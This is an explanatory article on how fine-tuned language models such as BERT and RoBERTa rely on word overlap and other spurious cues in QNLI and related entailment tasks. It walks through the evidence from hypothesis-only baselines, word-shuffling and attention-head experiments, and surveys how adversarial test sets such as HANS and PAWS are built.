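# Spurious cues in pre-trained language models: what adversarial versions of QNLI and other entailment tasks show

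## What is QNLI, and what counts as a spurious cue?

A spurious cue, which some researchers call a shortcut, is a feature of the input that correlates with a label in a classifier's training data but does not make the label correct. In tasks that compare two sentences, the most familiar spurious cue is shared vocabulary. One such task is QNLI (Question-answering Natural Language Inference), in which the classifier is given a question and a sentence from Wikipedia and must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. A sentence that repeats the question's words often does contain the answer, so a classifier that does little more than match words can score well. To measure how much a classifier relies on word matching, researchers build test sets where word matching gives wrong answers. Some have also asked whether the text used to pre-train the model changes the result.

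### Pre-training and fine-tuning

These classifiers are language models trained in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict hidden words or the next word in a large corpus, without labels for any particular task. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, learned by filling in masked words and predicting whether one sentence followed another in the original text. *RoBERTa* (2019) describes a model of the same design trained on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 13 for BERT.

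Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained model and continues training on labelled examples of one task. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, describe the usual arrangement. The program joins the two sentences of a pair into one sequence, with a separator between them and a special marker in front. The model turns the sequence into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A small output layer with weight matrix W takes the vector x that belongs to the front marker and computes the probability of each label c for the pair X:

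P(c | X) = softmax(W · x)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and the rest of the model so that the correct label of each training pair gets a higher probability. This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a label from bad ones, so if the number of shared words helps predict the training labels, fine-tuning can strengthen that feature like any other.

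### GLUE and its sentence-pair tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks, all based on existing datasets, into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Anyone could download the training data, run a model on the test items and upload its predictions to a website, which scored them and ranked the model by its average over the nine tasks.

MNLI, QQP and QNLI are the three tasks that matter most for the study of word matching. In MNLI, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In an example from the dataset card on Hugging Face, the premise is "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography", the hypothesis is "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work", and the label is neutral. In QQP, the classifier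 decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The training sizes and label shares below come from the GLUE paper and from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), which counts the labels in each split.

| Task | What makes up a pair | Labels | Training pairs | Balance of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | premise, hypothesis | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 392,702 | about a third each |
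| QNLI | question, Wikipedia sentence | entailment, non-entailment | 104,743 | half each |
| QQP | two Quora questions | duplicate, not duplicate | about 364,000 | 63% not duplicate |

QNLI has a further 5,463 pairs for validation and 5,463 for testing. Its labels split evenly, so a classifier that ignores the input gets about 50%, and anything above that must come from the text of the pairs. The scores on the GLUE website measure in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. A cue that predicts the label in the training pairs will generally predict it in the test pairs too, so in-distribution accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that found the answer in the sentence from one that matched the words.

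### How QNLI came out of SQuAD

Wang and colleagues built QNLI, a classification task, from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each SQuAD item has a Wikipedia paragraph and a question that an annotator wrote about it, and one sentence of the paragraph contains the answer.

1. They paired each question with every sentence of its paragraph. A paragraph of five sentences thus yields five pairs, one of which holds the answer.
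2. They dropped pairs in which the question and the sentence had low word overlap.
3. They labelled a pair entailment if the sentence contained the answer and non-entailment if it did not.

The paper's appendix describes the selection more exactly. Wang and colleagues compared questions with sentences by averaging the word vectors in each. A word vector is a list of numbers representing a word, and words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The researchers kept every case where the sentence most similar to the question was not the answer sentence, and an equal number where the answer sentence was the most similar but another sentence was a close second.

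The selection was meant to make word overlap a less reliable guide to the answer. People who write questions about a paragraph tend to borrow its words, so picking the sentence most like the question often finds the answer. After the selection, this rule fails in half of the cases. Wang and colleagues state that their version of the task removes the assumption that "lexical overlap is a reliable cue". It also removes the assumption that an answer is always present.

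That statement describes the design's purpose, and there are reasons to doubt that the design fully achieved it. A QNLI classifier receives one pair at a time, not the whole paragraph, so the cue it can use is the amount of overlap in that pair. The selection controls how sentences rank within a paragraph, but no step makes the number of shared words equal across the two labels. Averaged word vectors also don't measure how many words two sentences share, because different words such as "people" and "inhabitants" can have similar vectors. Later experiments did find QNLI models matching words.

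The first release of QNLI had another flaw. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that it contained an artifact through which "the task could be modeled and solved as an easier task", and that they released a new version without it. The first release expired on 30 January 2019. Wang and colleagues do not say what the easier task was, but results from Liu and colleagues suggest that it was ranking. In their ranking method, the model scores several candidate sentences for the same question and is trained to put the one with the answer first. On the validation pairs of the first release, the same pre-trained large BERT model reached 90.5% when it classified pairs one at a time and 96.1% when it ranked them. Ranking helps if exactly one candidate is always right, because the model then only has to pick the best of two or three sentences. The artifact was therefore probably that the first release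 let systems group right and wrong sentences for the same question.

Ranking was still in use in July 2019, when, according to *RoBERTa*, recent leaderboard entries were mining candidate answers from the training set and comparing them with one another, which "significantly simplifies the task". RoBERTa scored 94.7% on the validation set by plain classification and 98.9% on the test set by ranking, though the test score also comes from several models combined. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, trained on both releases, ranking with the first and classifying with the second, and merged the results on the test set for a score of 96.0%. Leaderboard scores of this kind are a poor measure of how well a model judges a single pair, so a reader comparing QNLI results from 2019 needs to know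 which method produced them.

### Word overlap and the terms that go with it

Word overlap is the share of the words in one sentence of a pair that also occur in the other. For example, one training pair in Hugging Face's copy of QNLI, labeled entailment, has the question "What was the median income for a household in the city?" Its sentence begins "The median income for a household in the city was $26,969" and goes on to give the figure for families. Counting "the" twice, the question has eleven words, and all except "what" occur in the sentence, so the overlap is 10/11, or 0.91. In the other direction, 16 of the sentence's 20 words occur in the question, which gives 0.80, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing the direction.

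Four more pairs from the same source show that the share of question words repeated in the sentence can be only loosely related to the label.

| Question | Sentence | Label | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many preseason games does each MLB team play? | Each team plays about 30 preseason games against other MLB teams. | entailment | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Why was Britain mainly interested in solid fuel rockets? | During the 1930s solid fuel rockets were under development in the Soviet Union and Britain. | non-entailment | 5/9 = 0.56 |
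| How many people live in Nigeria? | With approximately 182 million inhabitants, Nigeria is the most populous country in Africa … | entailment | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| What is another name for the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System? | It is planned to begin serving global customers upon its completion in 2020. | non-entailment | 1/10 = 0.10 |

The baseball pair and the rocket pair have the same overlap but opposite labels. The baseball sentence gives the number the question asks for, but the rocket sentence doesn't give Britain's reasons. The overlap also depends on how words are counted. The figures above ignore capitals and punctuation and require an exact match, so "play" and "plays" count as different words. Stripping word endings would put the baseball pair at 6/9.

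The rocket pair is a mild counterexample, meaning a training example whose label goes against the spurious cue. Some papers call these minority examples. RTE, the smallest general entailment task in GLUE, has a clearer one. The premise is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet", and the hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the label is non-entailment.

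Suppose a training set contained no counterexamples, so that every high-overlap pair was labeled entailment and every low-overlap pair was labeled not entailment. The rule "high overlap means entailment" and the rule "entailment means that the sentence contains the answer" would then fit the data equally well. Which rule the model learned would depend on its inductive bias, which is its preference for one rule over another when the training data fit both. Pre-training is one possible source of this preference. Counterexamples are evidence against the overlap rule, and a model that follows that rule will get them wrong during training.

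A challenge set is a test set built so that a known spurious cue points to the wrong label. QNLI-Adv, for instance, pairs each question with a copy of itself, so the two share every word but the copy doesn't answer the question. GLUE's pronoun task, WNLI, is close to a challenge set by accident. Some hypotheses appear in both its training and validation data, and a model that memorises the training labels will give the wrong label for the matching validation pairs. One of Wang and colleagues' baselines, a recurrent network trained on all the GLUE tasks together, scored 9.9% on the WNLI validation set, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

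Another way to look for cues is a partial-input baseline, a classifier given only one sentence from each pair. If it does well, that sentence alone must contain cues to the label, since the classifier cannot compare the two. Wang and colleagues used this check on a small, expert-written diagnostic set for GLUE. Two classifiers given only the hypotheses scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to guessing among three labels. The check cannot detect word overlap, because measuring overlap requires both sentences.

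### GLUE's human baseline and its present use

When GLUE launched, its best baseline averaged 70.0 points. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on the same tasks. For each task, crowdworkers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. Humans averaged 87.1 across the tasks and scored 91.2 on QNLI.

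BERT averaged only 80.5 but scored 92.7 on QNLI, ahead of the crowdworkers. That lead is hard to interpret because it is unclear which release of QNLI BERT's score comes from. Nangia and Bowman attribute both QNLI scores to the first release and report that BERT gained 1.6 points from the switch to the second. Yet the leaderboard showed the same 92.7 for BERT in late February 2019, after the switch. On the pairs where all five workers agreed, people scored 95.1 and BERT 93.6.

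In a side experiment in the same paper, Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on 500 examples per task. Its accuracy fell from 86.7 to 61.8 on MNLI, but only from 92.7 to 85.7 on QNLI. They suggest this is partly because QNLI and much of BERT's pre-training text both come from English Wikipedia. A simple cue in QNLI that BERT could learn from a few hundred pairs would produce the same pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

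Models had passed the human average on GLUE by early July 2019, when the best entry, XLNet, stood at 88.4. XLNet used the ranking method on QNLI, where it scored 98.6. Replacing that score with 93.9, its validation score by ordinary classification, would lower its nine-task average by about half a point, still above the human baseline. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress and offered a harder successor. They also noted that models reached 0.42 and people 0.80 on GLUE's diagnostic set, which contains pairs written to test particular points of language and is scored by a correlation measure on which 1 is perfect.

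GLUE has since become a familiar, easily run test for other questions. *EmbBERT* (2025) used it to evaluate language models that fit in two megabytes of memory, scoring them on the validation sets because the test labels are not public. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa on GLUE tasks to compare training algorithms. *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025) turned Vietnamese versions of MNLI and QNLI into search tests, in which a model must rank the entailed sentences above the others for the same query. For QNLI, this is in effect the ranking formulation of 2019, but ranking is now the stated task.

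## Which cues do entailment classifiers use?

On GLUE's small diagnostic set, classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did little better than guessing. Such classifiers do far better on larger datasets, whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote to fit assigned labels, because single words and phrases often reveal the label. These results don't show whether ordinary classifiers, which see both sentences, depend on those words and phrases or on word overlap. To study that, researchers altered the sentence pairs or switched off parts of the model.

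### Cues in the hypothesis alone

To run a partial-input baseline, a researcher deletes the same half of every pair, then trains and tests a new classifier on what remains. The accuracy to beat is that of always choosing the most common label, called the majority baseline.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports how accurately a classifier labels pairs from MNLI and SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, when it sees only the hypothesis. SNLI, which is not part of GLUE, has the same three labels as MNLI and about 570,000 pairs, whose premises are photograph captions. The classifier, fastText, represents a text by its single words and pairs of adjacent words, and uses no pre-trained language model. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. On MNLI it reached 53.9% for the genres in the training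 data and 52.3% for other genres. Always choosing the most common label gives about 35% on each of these test sets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports similar accuracy for a recurrent network, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

The cues come from the way people wrote the data. Given a premise, each crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many used shortcuts. For a false hypothesis, they wrote that nobody was there or that the person in the photograph was asleep. For one that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective. For a true one, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Gururangan and colleagues point out that workers may have learned this last shortcut from SNLI's own instructions, where the example turns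 two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Length is also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral.

They also report a cue that depends on both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that occur in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, predicting entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis would be right about 96% of the time. But this rule would apply to only about 3% of the pairs, so word overlap helps a classifier on SNLI less than these percentages might suggest.

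Poliak and colleagues tried eight further datasets. The hypothesis-only classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten and equalled it on the other four. The cues varied by dataset. In one, a program had made hypotheses by replacing single words, and ungrammatical hypotheses tended to be labelled non-entailment. In another, many hypotheses had the form "X was sentient", which a classifier can often judge from X alone. Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call that a flaw, because knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns are not is world knowledge.

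None of this work covers QNLI. QNLI may contain fewer spurious cues, because its sentences come from Wikipedia and its questions from SQuAD, and nobody wrote either with an entailment label in mind. But datasets converted from existing material can still contain such cues. The "sentient" dataset was also converted from older annotations, and a hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6% on it, against a majority baseline of 65.4%.

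The SNLI result also holds for a pre-trained model. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, which has 14 million parameters. The classifier reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. The words "nobody is" occur 1,784 times in the SNLI training hypotheses, always with the label contradiction. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, used the same model and dataset but reports the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. Both figures are above chance, but because they disagree, they show little else.

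ELECTRA-Small's hypothesis-only accuracy of 61.6% is lower than the 67.0% that fastText reached seven years earlier. Hypothesis-only accuracy therefore depends on the classifier, and any one figure is a lower bound on how well labels can be predicted from the hypotheses alone. A classifier can apparently learn these cues without pre-training.

### What a partial-input baseline leaves open

Román Jaimes argues that accuracy above 33.3% but below 61.6% probably comes from spurious cues, but the hypothesis-only baseline is not enough to show this. The baseline is a separate model trained on different input, and its success shows that a classifier could label the pairs it gets right without using the premise. An ordinary classifier may get the same pairs right by comparing the premise with the hypothesis.

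Gururangan and colleagues split each test set by whether fastText had labelled the pair correctly from the hypothesis alone, then compared how three full classifiers did on each part. The best of the three, DIIN, scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that fastText got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap of about 21 points supports some reliance, but a classifier that used only fastText's cues would have scored close to zero on the pairs fastText got wrong.

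A more direct test keeps the hypothesis and changes the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts its original premise, in which the girl is walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

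An ordinary RoBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on unedited SNLI, gave the new label for about 73% of the 300 edited pairs. Its accuracy was highest, at 90%, when a contradiction had become an entailment, but only 42% when a neutral pair had become an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning sign, not proof that the full classifier ignores the premise. Their title overstates this a little, given the 42% result. Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite premises in a similar way and found that ELECTRA-Small labelled both the original and the rewritten pair correctly 63.5% of the time.

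In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) avoid hand editing by replacing the premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset. The new premise is almost always unrelated to the hypothesis, so the correct label is neutral, or non-entailment where there are only two labels. Among cases where the classifier had originally predicted some other label, the score is the share in which it changes its answer. They preferred replacing the premise to deleting it because a classifier trained on pairs has never been trained on a hypothesis alone, so an odd answer to one might be a reaction to unfamiliar input rather than evidence of how the classifier treats normal pairs.

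Twelve models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answers for 46.9% to 81.8% of mismatched pairs. The worst model still predicted entailment or contradiction for more than half of them, so MNLI models do rely on the hypothesis. On RTE the range was 97.0% to 100%. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of QNLI's source that includes unanswerable questions, also changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time, even though a classifier given only the question does well on that dataset. The strength of a cue in the data is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model uses it.

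A dataset can contain spurious cues even when partial-input baselines fail on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with two altered versions of SNLI. The first has three copies of every pair, each with a different label and with the name of that label as its premise. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a classifier given both halves can get the label from the premise. A premise-only baseline would expose this cue, so the second version encodes the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction and A with D means neutral. Other combinations reuse the same letters so that no single letter determines the label. Both partial-input baselines fail on this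 version, although a classifier given both halves can get the label from the code words without understanding the sentences.

They also found a cue that occurs naturally in the data. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% with both sentences. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only classifier had missed. One of these pairs has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". A person wouldn't infer a contradiction from that one noun, but in the training captions, children who face a camera are usually smiling.

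Elazar and colleagues' test cannot detect reliance on word overlap, and neither can any partial-input baseline. The researchers point out that a classifier that used only overlap could score almost perfectly on their test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis and the classifier would correctly reject the pair.

### Shuffling the words of a question

Word overlap is easier to study because it does not depend on word order. If a classifier mainly matches words, scrambling one of the sentences should make little difference to its answers. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Out of Order* on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT), after fine-tuning each on GLUE tasks.

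For each model and task, they kept only validation examples that the model had labelled correctly, in equal numbers for each label. Accuracy before any change is therefore 100%. In QNLI they put the words of the question in random order and left the Wikipedia sentence alone. They then computed a word-order sensitivity score,

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

where p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy expected from guessing, both in per cent. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed no answers, and 1 means that accuracy fell to chance. For QNLI, p was 89.42 and b was 50, so s = 10.58 / 50 = 0.21. This was the lowest score among the six tasks with two labels. In a further test they swapped two random nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

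| Task | What the classifier decides | Accuracy after shuffling (%) | s | Accuracy after noun swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | is the sentence grammatical? | 50.69 | 0.99 | 71.75 |
| RTE | does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.69 | 0.49 | 85.86 |
| QQP | do two Quora questions mean the same? | 83.19 | 0.34 | 86.90 |
| MRPC | do two sentences mean the same? | 83.89 | 0.32 | 96.51 |
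| SST-2 | is a film review positive? | 84.04 | 0.32 | 97.78 |
| QNLI | does the sentence answer the question? | 89.42 | 0.21 | 94.31 |

The CoLA row shows that the models can detect scrambled words when the task requires it. In QNLI, half of the pairs were labelled non-entailment to begin with, and a classifier makes no mistake by keeping that label, because non-entailment is a sensible answer to a scrambled question. The entailment pairs are therefore more informative. Even if every non-entailment pair kept its label, an average of 89.42% means that at least 79% of the entailment pairs kept theirs. For the noun swap, the same arithmetic gives at least 89%.

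In one of Pham and colleagues' examples, the question "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" is paired with a sentence stating that Phillips managed Apollo from January 1964 until the first manned landing in July 1969. A RoBERTa classifier correctly predicts entailment. It makes the same prediction, with a confidence of 0.96, when the words are shuffled into "Apollo the Phillips How missions long did manage?" It also predicts entailment, with a confidence of 0.99, when the two names are swapped to give "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", which the sentence does not answer.

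The scrambled version is weak evidence of a fault, because those eight words make only one sensible question and a person could work it out. Pham and colleagues cite studies in which people respond to scrambled sentences much as they do to normal ones, or favour a plausible meaning over the one the word order gives. The swapped version is stronger evidence because it is a well-formed question about something else, though a lenient reader might still assume it was a mistake. Some random noun swaps also leave the meaning unchanged, as when "and" joins the two nouns. So QNLI models make little use of word order, but the experiment doesn't show how many of their answers a careful person would call wrong.

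The result depends partly on the task. On ANLI, a harder entailment dataset where RoBERTa's base version gets only 51% right, the same experiment gave a sensitivity of 0.63. A small addition to fine-tuning also changes sensitivity. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from the task's own data apart from copies with two words swapped. They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned on the task as usual. On QNLI, this raised sensitivity from 0.18 for RoBERTa alone to 0.35. Ordinary validation accuracy rose only from 92.57% to an average of 92.71% over five runs.

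Two classifiers can thus have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy even though one is twice as sensitive to word order as the other. The extra training on spotting swapped words may only have taught the model to answer non-entailment whenever a question looks scrambled, without helping it use word order to judge normal questions. The tiny gain in ordinary accuracy is consistent with this. These results concern what a finished classifier uses, and don't show what happens when a model is pre-trained on shuffled text from the start.

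### Attention heads that match words

If word order matters so little, the models must be using something else, and Pham and colleagues looked for it inside RoBERTa. Such models update each word's vector by mixing in the vectors of other words, and an attention head sets the weights for one such mixture. If a head puts a large weight from "manage" in the question to "managed" in the sentence, much of the information in the vector for "managed" is added to the vector for "manage". RoBERTa-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

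The search for heads that link similar words went as follows.

1. Of 2,500 entailment pairs, they took the 1,776 that the classifier still labelled correctly in all five of their random shuffles.
2. For a shuffled copy of each pair, they listed the three largest weights between question words and sentence words in every head.
3. They picked the head whose three links joined the most similar spellings. The pair counted as a match if at most four single-letter edits would make all three linked pairs of words identical, and 1,590 pairs passed.
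4. They restored the original question and checked the same head again. This left 1,453 pairs.

Only 15 heads matched words in those 1,453 pairs, and three of them did 87% of the matching. The same three heads also did most of the matching in classifiers for QQP (76%), RTE (89%) and MRPC (83%). Pham and colleagues attribute this to all four classifiers starting from the same pre-trained RoBERTa. If they are right, the word-matching heads come from pre-training, and the classifiers use them after fine-tuning. Running the search on RoBERTa before fine-tuning would test this directly.

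Large attention weights between similar words do not show that the answer depends on those weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that attention patterns are correlations, and that a causal claim needs a test such as ablation, which disables a component to see what changes. Pham and colleagues ran this test by setting the weights of all 15 heads to zero. Accuracy on the 5,000 selected QNLI pairs fell from 100% to 75.5%, compared with 97.0% when they zeroed 15 heads chosen at random.

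They also give results for a random sample of 1,453 entailment pairs, and for a sample that adds an equal number of non-entailment pairs. Subtracting one set of results from the other gives an estimate for each label.

| Pairs | 15 random heads zeroed (%) | 15 matching heads zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 99.2 | 91.1 |
| Non-entailment (estimated) | about 97 | about 65 |
| All 5,000 | 97.0 | 75.5 |

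Disabling these heads mostly causes errors on non-entailment pairs. If matched words were the classifier's main evidence for entailment, removing the matches should instead turn entailment answers into non-entailment. The classifier may use these heads to detect that an important word in the question has no match in the sentence, or disabling them may simply bias the network towards answering entailment. Pham and colleagues reason that a fall in accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, when guessing gives 50%, means that the heads enable about half of the correct predictions. That estimate is shaky, because a general bias towards one label could produce much the same fall.

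The experiment shows that the classifier needs something from these 15 heads that it does not need from most others, but that may not be matching, because a head may do several jobs and zeroing it stops them all. Heads drawn at random from the same layers would have made a fairer control, since nine of the 15 matching heads are in the first three layers, where a random draw would put about four, and damage done early passes through every later layer. Zeroing heads also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. Elazar and colleagues raise the same objection to deleting the premise.

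A more basic limit is that disabling the heads cannot distinguish a classifier that only matches words from one that also checks what the sentence states about them. Matching words is not in itself a mistake, since anyone checking whether a sentence answers a question about Phillips and Apollo will look for those names in it.

### Matching in search models

Later work on this mechanism comes mostly from research on search engines. A cross-encoder reads a query and a passage together, as a QNLI classifier reads a question and a sentence, and scores how relevant the passage is. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) traces how one cross-encoder computes this score. Heads in the early layers measure how well each query word matches the passage. Later heads add up the results, giving rare words more weight, and send the total to the front marker, whose vector determines the output. The calculation resembles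 BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, but counts near-synonyms almost like exact matches. The heads' importance for exact matches and their importance for near-synonyms had a correlation of 0.9996.

*Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (2025) finds that attention heads link occurrences of the same term from the early to the middle layers, and link words with similar meanings in context from the middle layers on. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a larger study, *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*. They compared three BERT-based models of different sizes, both on the kind of text the models were trained for and on unfamiliar kinds, and used several methods so that the result would not depend on the weaknesses of one. The matching heads were among the most important components.

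These models learned to rank search results, so the findings carry over to QNLI only by analogy. They are consistent with Pham and colleagues' findings on where models match identical words, since 92% of the pairs in the RoBERTa search led to a head in the first three layers. They also suggest that exact matching is an early stage, after which a model may go on to compare meanings. Looking inside the model does not show which stage determines its prediction when the two conflict. To test that, researchers need pairs in which the sentence repeats the question's words but does not contain the answer.

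Vast and colleagues report that MiniLM, the smallest of their three models, seems to work mainly from signs that a passage is irrelevant, while the two larger models use signs that it is relevant. This could help explain the lopsided damage in QNLI. If RoBERTa's QNLI classifier also relied mainly on signs of irrelevance, zeroing its matching heads would remove much of the evidence against a sentence, and it would accept too many sentences, which is what happened.

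## How are adversarial entailment test sets built?

Ordinary entailment data contain few pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the MNLI training set for hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise. They found 2,158 labelled entailment and only 261 with another label. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a classifier could get them right by looking for the negation. Researchers who want to test whether models rely on word matching therefore have to write suitable pairs, alter existing ones or pick out the hard ones. Each method requires a way to check the labels and risks adding new cues.

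### Templates: HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether a classifier relies on any of three rules of thumb instead of the sentences' meaning.

| Rule | Predicts entailment if the hypothesis … | Pair for which the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
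| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

Every constituent is also a subsequence, and every subsequence has full lexical overlap. To separate the rules, McCoy and colleagues left subsequences out of the lexical-overlap examples and constituents out of the subsequence examples.

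HANS has ten templates for each rule, five for which the rule gives the right label and five for which it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each template produces 1,000 pairs, which makes 10,000 per rule and 30,000 in all. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a classifier that follows the rules gets nearly all the entailments right and nearly all the other pairs wrong. Its overall score of about 50% would look like guessing, so the results for the two labels need to be read separately.

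The vocabulary is restricted in two ways. Every noun is a plausible subject or object for the verbs it appears with, so a classifier can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something implausible, such as books reading students. Verbs such as "believed", which can take either a noun or a whole clause, must occur at least 50 times in each construction in the MNLI training set. This ensures that a classifier trained on MNLI has seen the verb used both ways, even if it gets these pairs wrong.

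The grammar of each template determines the label of its pairs, so nobody had to label pairs one by one. McCoy and colleagues also asked people to judge a sample. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, but 95 crowdworkers averaged only 76%, compared with the 92% that Nangia and Bowman measured for people on MNLI. Some of the sentences are hard to read, such as "The judges heard the actors resigned". The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so their mistakes probably do not come from matching words.

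HANS uses two labels, entailment and non-entailment, instead of MNLI's three, because for many pairs it is unclear whether the hypothesis is contradicted or merely unsupported. If a model answers neutral or contradiction, the answer counts as non-entailment.

The main weakness is that the 30,000 pairs come from only 30 sentence patterns. A classifier trained on similar pairs could memorise those patterns and still rely on matching words in all other sentences. McCoy and colleagues checked for this by leaving some patterns out of the training data. What the classifiers learned carried over to some of the missing patterns but not others.

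Templates are still in use. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tests a method that turns the premise into an image before judging the hypothesis. Its template set is designed to make shared words and shared word sequences useless as cues, and it uses only a few nouns and verbs that are easy to picture, such as "laughs". QNLI-Adv has the simplest template, which replaces the sentence with a copy of the question.

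### Word swapping and back-translation: PAWS

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) uses real sentences from Quora and Wikipedia. The task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, as in QQP, and the spurious cue is again word overlap. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 pairs in QQP with exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. They made new pairs by swapping words.

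1. A program tags each word with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations.
2. It refills the sentence from left to right with the same words and phrases, putting each only where the tag fits. In "flights from New York to Florida", the two places can trade positions.
3. A language model scores the results. The program keeps the best new sentence if its log-probability is no more than 3 below that of the original.
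4. Crowdworkers accept, correct or reject the new sentence without seeing the original.
5. Five people judge whether the two sentences are paraphrases, and the pair stays only if at least four agree.

A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Only about 3% of candidates reach the crowdworkers, who accept or correct 88% of them. The labels are fairly clear-cut. Even before low-agreement pairs were dropped, individual judgements matched the majority 92.0% of the time for Quora and 94.7% for Wikipedia.

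Swapping usually changes the meaning. Among the pairs that people judged, 67% of those from Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia were not paraphrases. A classifier could do well on such a set by always answering "not a paraphrase", so Zhang and colleagues also needed paraphrases with high overlap. They made these by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, with five versions in each direction, and keeping results that used nearly the same words as the original (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between word counts). They also selected for changes in word order, such as from "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" to "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". Of the 26,897 pairs made this way, 94.9% were paraphrases.

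The weakness is that a pair's label can almost be predicted from how the pair was made. Swapped pairs contain exactly the same words, while back-translation often replaces one, such as "formed" with "founded". A classifier trained on a plain mixture of the two could learn that identical words indicate a different meaning, which reverses the old cue. To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues pair the swapped version of a sentence with the back-translated version of the same sentence, which helps counter this. If only the swap changed the meaning, the new pair is a non-paraphrase whose words also differ in places.

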